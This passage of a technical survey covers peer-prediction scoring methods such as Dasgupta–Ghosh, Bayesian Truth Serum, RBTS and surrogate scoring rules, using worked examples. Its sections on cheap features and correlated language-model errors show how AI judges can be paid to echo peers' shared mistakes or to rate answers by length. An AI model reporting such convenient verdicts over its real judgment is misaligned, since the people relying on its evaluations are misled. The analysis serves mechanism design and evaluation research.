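The guarantee fails if raters coordinate on a pattern. In Frongillo's example, two raters always see the same signal, which is equally likely to be H or L. They average ¼ per batch if they report honestly, but score 1 on every batch if both always report H, L, H, L regardless of what they see.

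With graded evidence, the ties disappear even if the peer follows the announced threshold. Frongillo and colleagues consider the Gaussian model with equal amounts of quality and noise and a threshold of 0, which satisfies G(τ) = F(τ). A rater's signals for four items are

10, −10, −10 and −1.

An honest rater reports H, L, L, L and scores zero. If the rater reports H, L, L, H instead, the peer will almost certainly agree on the first three items. The score is then 1 if the peer passes the last item and 0 if not. The paper's formula for the Gaussian model gives about a 0.34 chance that the peer passes it, although the paper prints 0.28. The rater therefore expects to score about a third of a point by passing an item they think is below the threshold.

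The calculation extends to batches of any size. If the peer applies the same rule to every item, the expected determinant for a group of *n* items is *n* times

the sum, over the items that the rater marks H, of (pₜ − p̄),

where pₜ is the probability that the peer passes item *t*, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities over the group. Each item above the average adds to this sum if the rater marks it H, and each item below it subtracts. The best strategy is to pass exactly the items that are above the group's average. (Passing exactly the others in both groups earns the same.)

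So raters do best to grade on a curve, which can lead to absurd verdicts in small batches. In the four-item version, a rater with two excellent items in a pair must reject one, and a rater with two terrible items must pass one. Hiding the pairs doesn't solve this, because a rater who passes any number of items other than two scores zero however the scorer pairs them. The best strategy is still to pass the two best items. In larger groups, the average varies less, and with two types of item the rater's cutoff approaches the base rate.

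If raters know which items are paired, marking the better item in each pair as H is also an equilibrium. In the acceptability example, its average score is 0.049 per batch, compared with 0.016 when both raters use the threshold of 0.5.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies batch scoring to language models. Several models judge another model's responses, and the method rewards them by comparing their judgments with one another over a batch of tasks.

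### Truth serums

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, published in 2004, asks each rater for a verdict and for a forecast of how many raters will report H. A verdict scores well if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than raters predicted on average. For an H, the score is

ln(actual share of H / geometric mean of the predicted shares of H),

and the score for an L is calculated in the same way. The rater also receives a score for the accuracy of the forecast.

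The method relies on raters' forecasts leaning toward what they saw. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example in which 70% of items are good, and raters see H for 80% of good items and 10% of bad ones. A rater who saw H predicts that 76% of raters will report H, while one who saw L predicts 34%. The rater who saw H therefore expects H to be more common than the average forecast. If there are very many raters, this rater expects to score 0.19 points for reporting H and −0.24 for reporting L.

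With only three raters, the same rater expects a score of −0.45 for honesty and 0.30 for lying. Each comparison then uses only one other rater's verdict, which the formula smooths to a share of ⅔ or ⅓ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. L's share is therefore never below ⅓, so L often looks surprisingly common when most raters expect H.

Witkowski and Parkes designed the *Robust Bayesian Truth Serum* (RBTS) to work with three or more raters. It asks for the same two reports and uses two other raters, a reference rater and a peer:

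1. The scorer takes the reference rater's forecast *y*.
2. If the rater being scored reports H, the scorer raises this forecast by δ, and if the rater reports L, lowers it by δ. Here δ is whichever is smaller, y or 1 − y, so the result stays between 0 and 1.
3. The scorer applies the quadratic rule, scaled to run from 0 to 1, to the shifted forecast, using the peer's verdict as the outcome.
4. The rater's own forecast earns a second score by the same rule.

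A rater who saw H has evidence that the reference rater lacks. If the reference rater also saw H, their forecast is 76.4%, but someone who knew both signals would say 79.5%. If the reference rater saw L, their forecast is 33.9%, but someone who knew both signals would say 66.4%. The forecast is too low in both cases, so the rater wants the scorer to raise it. For this part of the score, the rater can expect 0.79 from reporting H and 0.66 from reporting L.

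Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium in the binary-signal model. The raters must share a prior, but the scorer doesn't have to know it, and payments are never negative. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends the method to more than two signals. Unlike the score of Dasgupta and Ghosh, RBTS doesn't make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. If all raters report H and predict that everyone will, they each get the maximum of 2 points, while an honest rater who saw H in the example above expects 1.61.

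### Truth serums with graded evidence

Frongillo and colleagues analyse RBTS with a fixed δ. The expected difference in score between H and L is then proportional to the rater's own probability that the peer will report H, minus the forecast that the rater expects from the reference rater. An equilibrium threshold must satisfy

G(τ) = Q(τ),

where Q(τ) is the boundary rater's expectation of the probability that another rater assigns to a peer's signal being at or below τ. The boundary rater must expect others, on average, to be as optimistic about the peer as they are.

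In the acceptability example, this isn't true of a rater with a signal of 0.8. If the others use a threshold of 0.8, this rater thinks the peer will report H with probability 0.296. But the rater expects the reference rater's signal to be only 0.6 on average, which would lead to a forecast of 0.232. The rater wants the scorer to raise this forecast, and so does every rater with a signal above 0.5.

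With two types of item, the cutoff is again the base rate. Whatever signal the reference rater has, adding the rater's own evidence makes the item look better exactly when that evidence is more typical of acceptable items, which means that s is above q. The result therefore holds however the scorer chooses δ, and it also covers the original version of RBTS.

Raters in this example move more slowly under the original Bayesian Truth Serum. With very many raters, the best reply to 0.8 is about 0.70, and the best reply to 0.70 is about 0.63. Raters who keep revising end up at 0.5.

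### How thresholds settle

Under the best-response dynamics used for output agreement, a threshold equilibrium for the score of Dasgupta and Ghosh is stable if G − F is falling at the threshold and unstable if it is rising. The proof by Frongillo and colleagues shows this, although a summary in their main text reverses the two conditions. The argument is the same as for output agreement, with F in place of ½.

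In the Gaussian model, 0 is the only finite equilibrium under all the scores discussed here, as it is under output agreement. Under these scores, however, it is stable and the two uninformative equilibria are unstable. Unless raters start out completely unanimous, they end up passing half of the items. In peer grading, they would mark half of the assignments unsatisfactory, however good the class was.

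When quality and noise contribute equally to the signal, the best reply to any threshold τ is 2τ under output agreement, 0.27τ under the score of Dasgupta and Ghosh, and 0.38τ under RBTS. DMI gives the same 0.27τ if raters choose only among thresholds. Suppose the designer announces a threshold of 1, which 24% of items exceed, and all raters revise at once in each round:

| Items passed per 100 | Output agreement | Dasgupta–Ghosh | RBTS |
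|---|---|---|---|
| At the announced threshold | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| After one round | 8 | 42 | 39 |
| After two rounds | 0.2 | 48 | 46 |
| After three rounds | 0 | 49 | 48 |

RBTS is the slower of the two to reach the middle. (The paper's main text also has this reversed, but the proof is clear.) Frongillo and colleagues suggest that the slower change gives a designer more time to notice it and remind raters of the standard. Both move more slowly when the evidence is better. If the correlation between two raters' signals is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the factors are 0.63 and 0.86, so raters stay near the announced threshold for longer.

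The results are similar if raters can distinguish only a limited number of evidence levels. When evidence is noisy and the levels are equally common, Dasgupta and Ghosh's score has one stable threshold, in the middle, if the number of levels is even, and two, one on each side of the middle level, if it is odd. More thresholds become stable only when the evidence is very precise, and finer levels require greater precision.

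### Skewed and many-peaked evidence

To see how much depends on the symmetry of the Gaussian model, Frongillo and colleagues replaced the normal distribution of quality with a skewed one that has the same mean and variance. They again found a single finite equilibrium under each score. This equilibrium moves toward the longer tail, so a few outstanding essays in an otherwise ordinary class would raise the threshold. It remains unstable under output agreement and stable under the other scores.

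They also prove a general rule for the score of Dasgupta and Ghosh, given ordinary behaviour at the extremes. If a rater with the median signal thinks a peer's signal is more likely to be lower than higher, there is an equilibrium threshold above the median. The screening example fits this rule. Most replies are harmless, so the evidence of harm has a long upper tail. The median reply has evidence of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raters flag only replies above 0.5, which is 30% of them instead of half.

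With evidence that clusters around several peaks, the designer may gain some choice. Frongillo and colleagues looked at groups of items that are equally common and have the same amount of scatter:

- With two groups, centred at −1 and 1, the only stable threshold under the score of Dasgupta and Ghosh is 0, however precise the evidence.
- With three groups, centred at −2, 0 and 2, the threshold 0 is stable when the evidence is noisy. When it is precise, 0 becomes unstable, and there are two stable thresholds, at about −1 and 1.
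- With four groups and precise evidence there are five finite equilibria, of which three are stable.

The base-rate result explains why there is no choice of border when there are only two groups. An item's type is then its group, and a rater reports H whenever the evidence favours the upper group. If the two groups have equal scatter, the border for reporting H is halfway between their centres, even if 90% of the items belong to one group.

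With three groups of essays, a rater's best report depends on which essays the peers pass. Suppose a third of essays are poor, a third fair and a third good, and raters can usually tell which is which. If peers pass only good essays, a rater does better to report H when the chance that the essay is good exceeds one third. If peers pass fair essays too, a rater does better to report H when the chance that the essay is at least fair exceeds two thirds. Either convention can be stable, so a teacher can choose between them. But if the teacher wants to pass only the best half of the good essays, no convention of this kind will be stable.

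RBTS has the same number of equilibria in these cases, with the same stability, but the additional ones appear at lower precision. Designers using RBTS therefore have a choice of thresholds for a wider range of evidence.

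## Evidence that cannot be reduced to one number

So far, a rater's evidence has been a single number, and the question has been where raters set the threshold between yes and no. But an essay or a chatbot's answer has many features. Some of them, such as length, take no effort to notice, and every rater notices nearly the same thing. The designer then has to consider which features raters base their verdicts on, as well as where they set the threshold. Frongillo and colleagues mention this problem in a footnote, giving the example of raters who base their reports on an essay's first word, but set it aside.

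### A cheap feature that every rater sees

Suppose each rater gets two unrelated, normally distributed signals about an answer, one of its quality and one of its length. Quality is hard to judge, so two raters' quality signals have a correlation of only 0.3, while their length signals have a correlation of 0.9. Raters can report H for the better half of the answers or for the longer half. (The figures for this length example are an original calculation.)

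Under the score of Dasgupta and Ghosh, which subtracts chance agreement, what matters is the correlation ρ between the signals that raters act on. Two raters who split at the median agree with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, and would agree half the time by chance. Each therefore expects

arcsin(ρ)/π

per item. That is 0.10 if they report on quality and 0.36 if they report on length.

Reporting on quality and reporting on length are both equilibria. If the peers all report on length, a rater's quality signal doesn't help predict their reports, so the rater does best to report on length too. The proof of honesty for binary signals applies to either convention, because every step still holds when "long" and "short" replace H and L. The scorer has only the reports, and a correlation-based score measures only how closely two lists of reports are related. Determinant mutual information widens the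 gap because it squares the covariance, so reporting on length scores about 13 times as high as reporting on quality.

This doesn't contradict the theorems that no strategy scores higher than honesty. Those theorems compare an honest report with distortions of a signal that already fits the report format. A rater whose evidence is two numbers, but who can report only yes or no, has to discard most of that evidence. The highest-scoring convention for choosing the verdict keeps the part on which raters agree most.

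Raters don't need a plan to end up there. Suppose they report H when quality + *w* × length is above zero, where the weight *w* is small. A rater's best forecast of the peer's total is 0.3 × quality + 0.9*w* × length, so the best reply is to give length three times the weight that the others give it. If everyone revises at once, a trace of attention to length soon takes over:

| | Weight on length, relative to quality | Verdicts unchanged from judging on quality alone | Average pay per item at $1 a point |
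|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 99.7% | 9.7 cents |
| After 2 rounds | 0.09 | 97% | 9.9 cents |
| After 4 rounds | 0.81 | 78% | 18 cents |
| After 6 rounds | 7.29 | 54% | 35 cents |

Reporting on quality alone is thus an unstable equilibrium, like the informative threshold under output agreement. Dasgupta and Ghosh's score stabilizes the threshold once the evidence is reduced to one number, but it doesn't stabilize the choice of what goes into that number. The example leaves out effort. If judging quality takes effort, raters have a further reason to look only at length.

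### Yes Men

A rater who has read the item carefully may still misreport because they know something about the peer's tastes. Miller and colleagues warned of this in their original paper, giving the example of an economist on an interdisciplinary review panel who knows enough computer science to guess how the computer scientists will see a proposal.

In the earlier two-type example, H is the better report whenever the peer's chance of reporting H is above about 0.63. An economist who saw L would normally put that chance at 0.54. But if the peer is a computer scientist and the proposal is of a kind that computer scientists love, the economist may put it at 0.7 and do better to report H, despite having seen L.

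Miller and colleagues compare this to Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of "Yes Men", in which a worker has one signal about the value of a business decision and another about how much the boss will like it. No scoring function can get the worker to report the first signal without influence from the second, so the worker at least partly tells the boss what the boss already thinks.

They propose asking about each dimension separately. Restaurant reviewers would rate food, decor and service, and panel members would rate a proposal from each discipline's standpoint. This works if nothing else that raters notice helps them predict the peer's answers. The number of diners that night, for example, does no harm unless it helps predict how others will rate the food.

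That condition is hard to meet because the designer has to think of every such clue in advance. For an essay, these might include length, grammar, formatting, tone and the author's name. Separate questions also don't guarantee that raters answer the question asked. In the length example, on a form that asked about quality and length separately, a "quality" verdict based on length would still score 0.36 if the peers also based theirs on length.

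Miller and colleagues add that raters often can't exploit what they know. If the scorer makes forecasts with a complex algorithm and raters don't know who their peer will be, they can't tell which false report would help. This gives some protection against reports based on guesses about one peer's taste, but much less against reports based on length, which a rater can expect every peer to see.

### Occasional checks against the truth

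*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) uses the problem of easily observed features to argue against peer prediction itself. In its model, a rater can spend a fixed amount of effort to see a high-quality signal, or see a low-quality signal with no effort. In the extreme case the paper analyses, the effortless signal is unrelated to quality and identical for all raters.

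They first prove that no method can always make honesty the best-paid equilibrium without information about how signals are distributed. Suppose such a method can elicit two kinds of evidence, and the one that pays raters better is an easily observed feature rather than the evidence the designer wants. Raters then prefer to report the easy feature, and the method cannot detect this. If the wanted evidence takes more effort, raters prefer the easy feature even when both pay the same. The theorem doesn't cover the score of Miller and colleagues, which requires the signal distribution.

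The designer can break the tie with a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, who grades some of the items. Raters can then be scored against the assistant on those items and against each other on the rest. Gao and colleagues compare this with a simpler scheme that pays a flat amount for every unchecked item. They prove that the simpler scheme never needs more checks than the first if the peer-scoring method meets two conditions when no items are checked and effort is no burden to raters. Reporting the low-effort feature must be an equilibrium, and everyone must earn more from it than from honest reporting. Under mild further assumptions, all the methods they knew of that need no prior meet both conditions.

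The length example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose judging quality costs a rater two cents' worth of effort. The assistant ignores length, and its quality judgments have a correlation of 0.3 with each rater's. Both schemes pay a dollar per point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula.

- With a flat payment for unchecked items, effort earns 9.7 cents on each checked item and nothing on the others. It is worth two cents if the assistant checks at least 21% of the items.
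- With peer scoring on unchecked items, honest raters earn 9.7 cents on every item, or 7.7 after effort. Raters who report on length earn 35.6 cents on each unchecked item and nothing on checked ones. Honesty pays more only if the assistant checks at least 78%.

The comparison holds peer prediction to a stricter standard than making honesty an equilibrium. In this example, honesty is an equilibrium of the peer-scored scheme even without checks, because a lone rater who switches to length while the others judge quality earns nothing. A designer who trusts raters to stay at that equilibrium could disregard the 78%, but it is the unstable one. With checks on a share *p* of items, a small weight on length is multiplied by 3(1 − *p*) in each round, so the assistant would have to check two-thirds of the items to stop it from growing.

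Checks also solve the threshold problem. In the acceptability example, a designer who can learn the truth might pay 1 for an H on an acceptable item, charge 4 for an H on an unacceptable one, and pay nothing for an L. A rater with signal *s* then expects 5*s* − 4 from reporting H, which is positive only when *s* is above 0.8, whatever other raters do and however rarely the designer checks. If the check is a trusted evaluator's own verdict, the repaired payment table with the cutoff of 0.296 also makes raters report H only above 0.8. The table is stable here because a trusted evaluator's threshold stays at 0.8.

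The case for checks also rests on assumptions. Gao and colleagues count the number of checks but treat rewards as free, which suits grades and badges better than wages. They also assume that a designer can almost always obtain some trusted reports at a cost. This is reasonable for a class with teaching assistants but much less so for the tasks that motivate Qiu and colleagues, where the models being tested are more capable than the available graders.

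In *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), Xu, Zhang and colleagues replied that they "refute, or at least qualify" the claim in the subtitle. One of them, Paul Resnick, also co-authored the original peer-prediction method. They rate each method by the share of items a designer would have to check against the truth to motivate effort at the same cost. In their simulation, 50 raters each label 50 items with one of four answers, choose how hard to work, and receive pay according to their rank. At an effort level of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, output agreement did better than checking 60% of the items. Correlated Agreement did slightly worse than checking 50%, and determinant mutual information did poorly because its scores are very noisy.

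These results show that peer comparison can detect laziness efficiently. But the simulated raters always report what they observe, and those who make less effort observe more random noise. They have no shared, easy-to-observe feature to report instead, so the simulation doesn't test the case on which the earlier theorem relies.

### Paying more for costlier evidence

Another reply is to accept the objection and change the score. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, begin with the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows the answer also knows that most others will say Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck assume more generally that raters who have more expertise, or who make more effort, know what less careful raters believe. They ask raters for their considered judgment and let them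 add the judgments that a hastier rater would give.

The score rewards each level of evidence only for what it adds to the levels that take less effort. In the paper's worked example, raters can look at an essay's length, writing and quality, and good writing and good quality go together in 80% of essays. When raters are scored by their total mutual information with a peer's signals, one who judges all three gets 0.9305, and one who skips quality, the hardest part, still gets 0.919, almost 99% as much. Once the peer's length and writing signals are known, however, the first rater gets 0.0115 for information about the peer's quality signal, and the second gets only 0.0041.

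Even that advantage is a difference between two tiny numbers. To make careful reading worthwhile for the two most efficient of ten raters, the scorer has to weight the quality part by about 424 and the writing part by 0.56. With those weights, the other eight raters' best option is to do nothing.

With many items, the scorer can apply this idea simply by measuring chance agreement only on items that share the same easy-to-check features. In the length example, the second item in Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula would be an answer of the same length. Raters who report on length would then match about as often on both items and earn nothing on average, while those who report on quality would still earn 9.7 cents. A small weight on length would shrink from round to round instead of tripling. Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose a similar score for workers who may copy from a chatbot, with the language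 model's own label as the easy-to-check feature.

This requires the scorer to know which features take little effort to notice, or to learn them from a large number of items. Kong and Schoenebeck have a version that learns them, but they also assume that evidence comes in levels, so that nobody can judge quality without noticing the writing. At least two raters must find it worth the effort to reach the top level.

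A designer could also leave the payments alone and correct the verdicts afterwards. Lu and Kong (2023), in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, consider reviewers who favour papers with long proofs. If half of the reviews are an automatic "accept", a paper that only 20% of careful reviewers would accept gets 60%. Each reviewer also predicts the other reviewers' verdicts. The corrected score takes the share of accepts, subtracts the share that the predictions imply for a typical paper under the same bias, and divides by a measure of how closely two reviewers' verdicts are related. With enough reviewers, it ranks papers correctly even if each paper has a different bias. But it assumes that reviewers report honestly and that their predictions fully reflect the bias. Reviewers who are unconsciously swayed by a long proof, as in Lu and Kong's example, may not account for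 that bias in their predictions.

### Raters who differ from one another

Raters also differ in which features they notice and how they use the scale. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that no method can give such a mixed population a strict reason to be honest if the scorer collects only verdicts and knows nothing about how the raters' signals are distributed. The scorer could learn from past data how each pair of raters' reports are related, but this would take far too many reports.

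One approach is to group raters by their reporting behaviour and learn only how the groups are related, rather than how each pair of raters is related. In peer grading, one group might grade accurately, another might use only A and E, and a third might swap good grades for bad ones. An A from someone in the second group could then earn credit when an accurate grader gives a B. Honesty is only approximately the best strategy, and the error depends on how alike the members of a group are. In eight sets of real crowdsourcing data, the error from grouping was small even with few groups.

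Agarwal and colleagues expect Dasgupta and Ghosh's simpler score to work for yes-or-no reports even when raters differ, because it needs only a positive correlation between raters. Differences in threshold also do little harm when evidence is graded, since with two types of item the best cutoff doesn't depend on the peer's threshold. Differences in what raters look at are more serious. Grouping raters would put those who base their reports on length together and reward them for their consistency, since the reports don't show that length is the wrong feature.

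*Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) covers raters whose signals differ in detail. In a weather example, experts observe a continuous signal and others know only whether sun is more likely than rain. Each rater chooses which kind of report to give, and under the payment rule it is an equilibrium for all raters to report honestly in the form that matches their own signal. The scorer must know how every kind of signal is distributed, and signals must be independent given the truth. Han and colleagues call the independence assumption standard, and the two-type results for the acceptability example also use it.

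### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models' signals are clearly not independent given the truth, because one model's mistakes help predict another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random choice. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, against an expected 13%.

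Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but using models from different companies only partly reduces the overlap. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though there is no publicly known link between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture, so better judges may not be more independent.

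More recent measurements also show that models' errors are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models get a question wrong, they pick the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 95% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

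That 0.77 overstates how much the models share a defect, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The multiple-choice figures have a different limitation for yes-or-no verdicts. Two judges that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same items. The closest measurement is a third test by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd one would make all the models look wrong together.

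Even a smaller correlation would distort the scores. Suppose two AI judges each classify 80% of items correctly, half of the items are acceptable, and mistakes are equally common on acceptable and unacceptable items. If the mistakes are independent, the judges agree on 68% of items and earn 18 cents per item under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the judges agree on 84% and earn 34 cents. Kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.68, though neither judge is more accurate.

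In the binary-signal model, honesty is still an equilibrium here, but "honest" means reporting what one saw, including the shared mistake. A judge that sees through the mistake is worse off if it says so. Suppose its peers pass half of all items but 80% of the answers that contain a certain persuasive error. A judge that spots the error is sure that the answer is unacceptable, yet it expects to gain 30 cents by reporting H and to lose 30 cents by reporting L. The payments therefore push the most perceptive judge to act as a Yes Man, and it no longer holds that a rater should report H only when it thinks an answer is more likely to be acceptable than the base rate.

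Adding checks to the peer score would make L the better report for that judge only if a trusted evaluator who also recognises the error graded more than three-eighths of the items. If unchecked items earned a flat payment instead of a peer score, checking any share of the items would be enough.

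## Asking raters for more than a yes or no

A yes-or-no form makes raters round their evidence before they submit it, and the payments influence how they round. If the form has room for a grade, a number or a probability, the designer can pay for the fuller report and do the rounding afterwards. The methods that do this differ in how much rounding they leave to the rater and in what the scorer has to know. (The figures for the acceptability example and the results for items of two types are again original calculations.)

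### Several grades, merged afterwards

Dasgupta and Ghosh's score works less well on forms with more than two grades. Suppose raters grade essays from 1 to 5. Shnayder and colleagues point out that seeing a 1 can raise the chance that the peer gives a 2, as well as the chance that the peer gives a 1. Raters then earn more if they all report 1 whether they see a 1 or a 2. The score avoids this problem only if seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely from the peer. In data from 17 online courses, this condition held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none with four or five.

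Their remedy, *Correlated Agreement*, gives credit for near misses. The scorer draws up a *score matrix* C, a table with a row and a column for each grade. The entry C(a, b) is 1 if grades a and b occur together on the same item more often than chance would explain, and 0 otherwise. For the essays, the ones would lie on the diagonal and next to it. A rater earns

C(rᵢ, rⱼ) − C(rᵢ, rₖ),

where rⱼ is the peer's report on the same item and rₖ is the peer's report on another item. With two grades, this is Dasgupta and Ghosh's score.

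The earlier proof for two signals carries over. Honest raters earn the excess from every pair of grades that occurs together more often than chance would predict, and nothing from the other pairs, so no other strategy can earn more. Raters who ignore what they saw average zero. Shnayder and colleagues call this combination *informed truthfulness*. The guarantee needs only two raters and three items if the scorer knows which entries of the score matrix are ones. Otherwise the scorer can estimate the matrix from many items, and the guarantee becomes approximate.

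The proof assumes that each grade is itself a signal. If a grade covers a range of evidence, raters near its borders may again gain by misreporting. In the Gaussian model, Frongillo and colleagues find that the borders between grades settle in places that the designer doesn't choose. But having several borders lets the designer choose which one separates H from L. In their *report mapping*, raters submit one of several grades under Correlated Agreement, and the designer then merges the grades into H and L. With three grades, for example, H can mean the top grade or the top two.

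The results depend on the score matrix and on the *precision* of the evidence, which is 1 divided by the variance of a rater's noise when quality has a variance of 1:

- **Credit for exact matches only.** With three grades and a precision of 2, Frongillo and colleagues report stable borders at about −0.5 and 0.5. Solving their equations gives −0.39 and 0.39, so the designer can pass 37% or 63% of the items. Below a precision of 1.5, the two borders merge at 0 and the middle grade disappears. Four grades require a precision of about 4.
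- **Credit for neighbouring grades too.** With three grades, this fails because the middle grade neighbours both others. A rater who reports it gets credit whatever the peer reports, on both items, and so always scores zero. With four grades and a precision of 1, the stable borders are at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The designer can then pass 30%, 50% or 70% of the items.

The second matrix is safer when evidence is noisy. It has a single stable set of borders, and simulations with up to eight grades show the same pattern. Under exact matching, raters may also stop using a grade. With three grades, it is stable for nobody to use the lowest one and for the border between the other two to be at 0.

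The designer can only choose among these borders. With the four-grade form, a teacher who wants to pass the best 20% of essays has to pass 30% instead. Better evidence doesn't bring the border closer to 20%. At a precision of 9, the available shares are 34%, 50% and 66%.

If items are simply acceptable or unacceptable, extra grades don't enforce any new borders. Let q be the share of acceptable items and s the rater's own probability that this one is acceptable. The peer's chance of giving grade b then differs from that grade's usual frequency by

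(s − q) · d(b),

where d(b) is how much more often peers give the grade to acceptable items than to others. The rater's evidence affects only the first factor. Whatever the matrix, the grade that pays best is therefore the same for a rater at 0.51 as for one at 0.99.

The designer can achieve at most a tie. Suppose the acceptability example has four grades with borders at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The matrix of Shnayder and colleagues then gives credit whenever both raters' grades are on the same side of 0.5, so the top two grades always pay the same. A rater at 0.79 can therefore report the second-highest grade without losing money, while following the 0.8 border on a yes-or-no form costs that rater 19 cents under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. But a rater who doesn't bother to separate the top two grades loses nothing either.

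### Scoring a probability without the truth

If raters report how likely an item is to be acceptable, the designer can apply any threshold to their answers. If the designer knew the truth, a proper scoring rule would reward honest reports. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) show how to get the same average scores from a noisy substitute for the truth.

At least three raters give a probability for each item. To score one of them, the scorer picks a peer and turns the peer's probability into a yes or no by a random draw, so that a report of 0.7 becomes a yes seven times in ten. This draw is the substitute. Let h₁ be the share of acceptable items for which it is a yes, and h₀ the share of unacceptable ones. Let S(r, 1) be what the scoring rule would pay for a report r if the item were acceptable, and S(r, 0) what it would pay if not. The rater gets

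[(1 − h₀) · S(r, 1) − (1 − h₁) · S(r, 0)] / (h₁ − h₀) if the substitute is a yes, and

[h₁ · S(r, 0) − h₀ · S(r, 1)] / (h₁ − h₀) if it is a no.

These payments overshoot just enough to cancel the substitute's errors, so they average exactly S(r, 1) for an acceptable item and S(r, 0) for an unacceptable one.

In the acceptability example with honest peers, h₁ is ⅔ and h₀ is ⅓. Suppose the scoring rule pays 1 minus the squared error, and a rater who thinks an item has a 0.8 probability of being acceptable reports 0.8. Scored against the truth, the rater would get 0.96 if the item is acceptable and 0.36 if it isn't, for an expected payment of 0.84. Scored against a peer's verdict instead, the rater would get 1.56 after a yes and −0.24 after a no. The rater expects a yes with probability 0.6, so the expected payment is still 0.84. But the standard deviation of the payment rises from 0.24 to 0.88,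 so luck matters more.

The scorer still has to find h₁ and h₀, and Liu and colleagues do this by counting agreement. If q is the share of acceptable items, then

- one substitute is a yes with probability q·h₁ + (1 − q)·h₀,
- two substitutes from different raters are both a yes with probability q·h₁² + (1 − q)·h₀², and
- three are all a yes with probability q·h₁³ + (1 − q)·h₀³.

The scorer can observe all three frequencies and solve for the three unknowns. Suppose the frequencies are 53.3%, 31.1% and 19.3%. Then substitutes must be a yes two-thirds of the time for 60% of the items and one-third of the time for the other 40%. The frequencies don't show which of these two groups is the acceptable one, so the scorer also needs to know whether more than half of the items are acceptable.

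An even split, as in the acceptability example, leaves the groups indistinguishable. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, an earlier version of the work, suggest adding items with known answers to make the split uneven. A scorer who assumes that peers favour acceptable items doesn't need the extra fact.

With unlimited items and raters, honest reporting is the best strategy whatever the peers do, as long as their reports contain some information about the truth. With *N* raters and *M* items, the error in the score shrinks roughly like 1/N + √(ln M / M), and honesty remains strictly best once *N* and *M* are large enough. The theorem also requires each rater to apply the same rule to every item. Liu and Chen prove that no method can make honesty strictly best against all peers if raters may change their rule from item to item.

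### The same correction for a yes or no

Liu and Chen also score plain verdicts, though they assume binary signals. With graded evidence, the correction solves the threshold problem for items of two types, even on a yes-or-no form. The designer starts from the payments used earlier for items with a known answer: 1 for an H on an acceptable item, −4 for an H on an unacceptable one, and 0 for an L. If peers use a threshold of 0.8, h₁ is 0.36 and h₀ is 0.04. Under the formula, an H then earns 11 if the peer also reports H and −4.625 if the peer reports L.

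Reporting H is worthwhile when the chance that the peer reports H is above 4.625/15.625, or 0.296. The repaired payment table from earlier has the same cutoff, but here the scorer estimates it from the reports, which makes the 0.8 threshold much more stable. Under the fixed table, a small drift in the peers' threshold pushed everyone further from 0.8. Here the cutoff moves with the peers' threshold, so 0.8 remains a rater's best threshold whatever informative threshold the others use.

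The correction needs a lot of data. The table shows how accurately the scorer can place a border at 0.8 with three raters on each of 10,000 items:

| What the scorer uses | Standard error of the border |
|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 0.06 |
| Verdicts and the known share of acceptable items | 0.01 |
| Probabilities, turned into a yes or no by random draws | 0.07 |
| Probabilities, multiplied together directly | 0.01 |

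The last row uses the fact that, on average, the product of two reported probabilities equals the chance that both draws are a yes. Asking for probabilities therefore greatly reduces the data needed, but only if the scorer doesn't convert them into yes-or-no answers before estimating h₁ and h₀.

A small error in these estimates does limited harm. If h₁ is one percentage point too low and h₀ one point too high, a rater whose honest report is 0.8 does best by reporting 0.82, but gains only about 0.0004 points over reporting honestly. Liu and colleagues' general bound is far looser and would allow the score to be off by about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

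They also applied the score to 14 existing sets of human judgments on questions with known answers. On nine of these sets, its correlation with people's true quadratic scores was above 0.8. No rival score did so on more than six. This is evidence that the score can identify good forecasters, but not that it makes people honest, because these people's pay hadn't depended on it.

The method depends heavily on raters' signals being independent given the truth. Liu and colleagues say that, without access to the truth, no method can elicit honest predictions from raters who can coordinate on side information. If all the raters judge answers by length, the three frequencies will separate long items from short ones, and the scorer will treat length as acceptability.

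### Reporting a number

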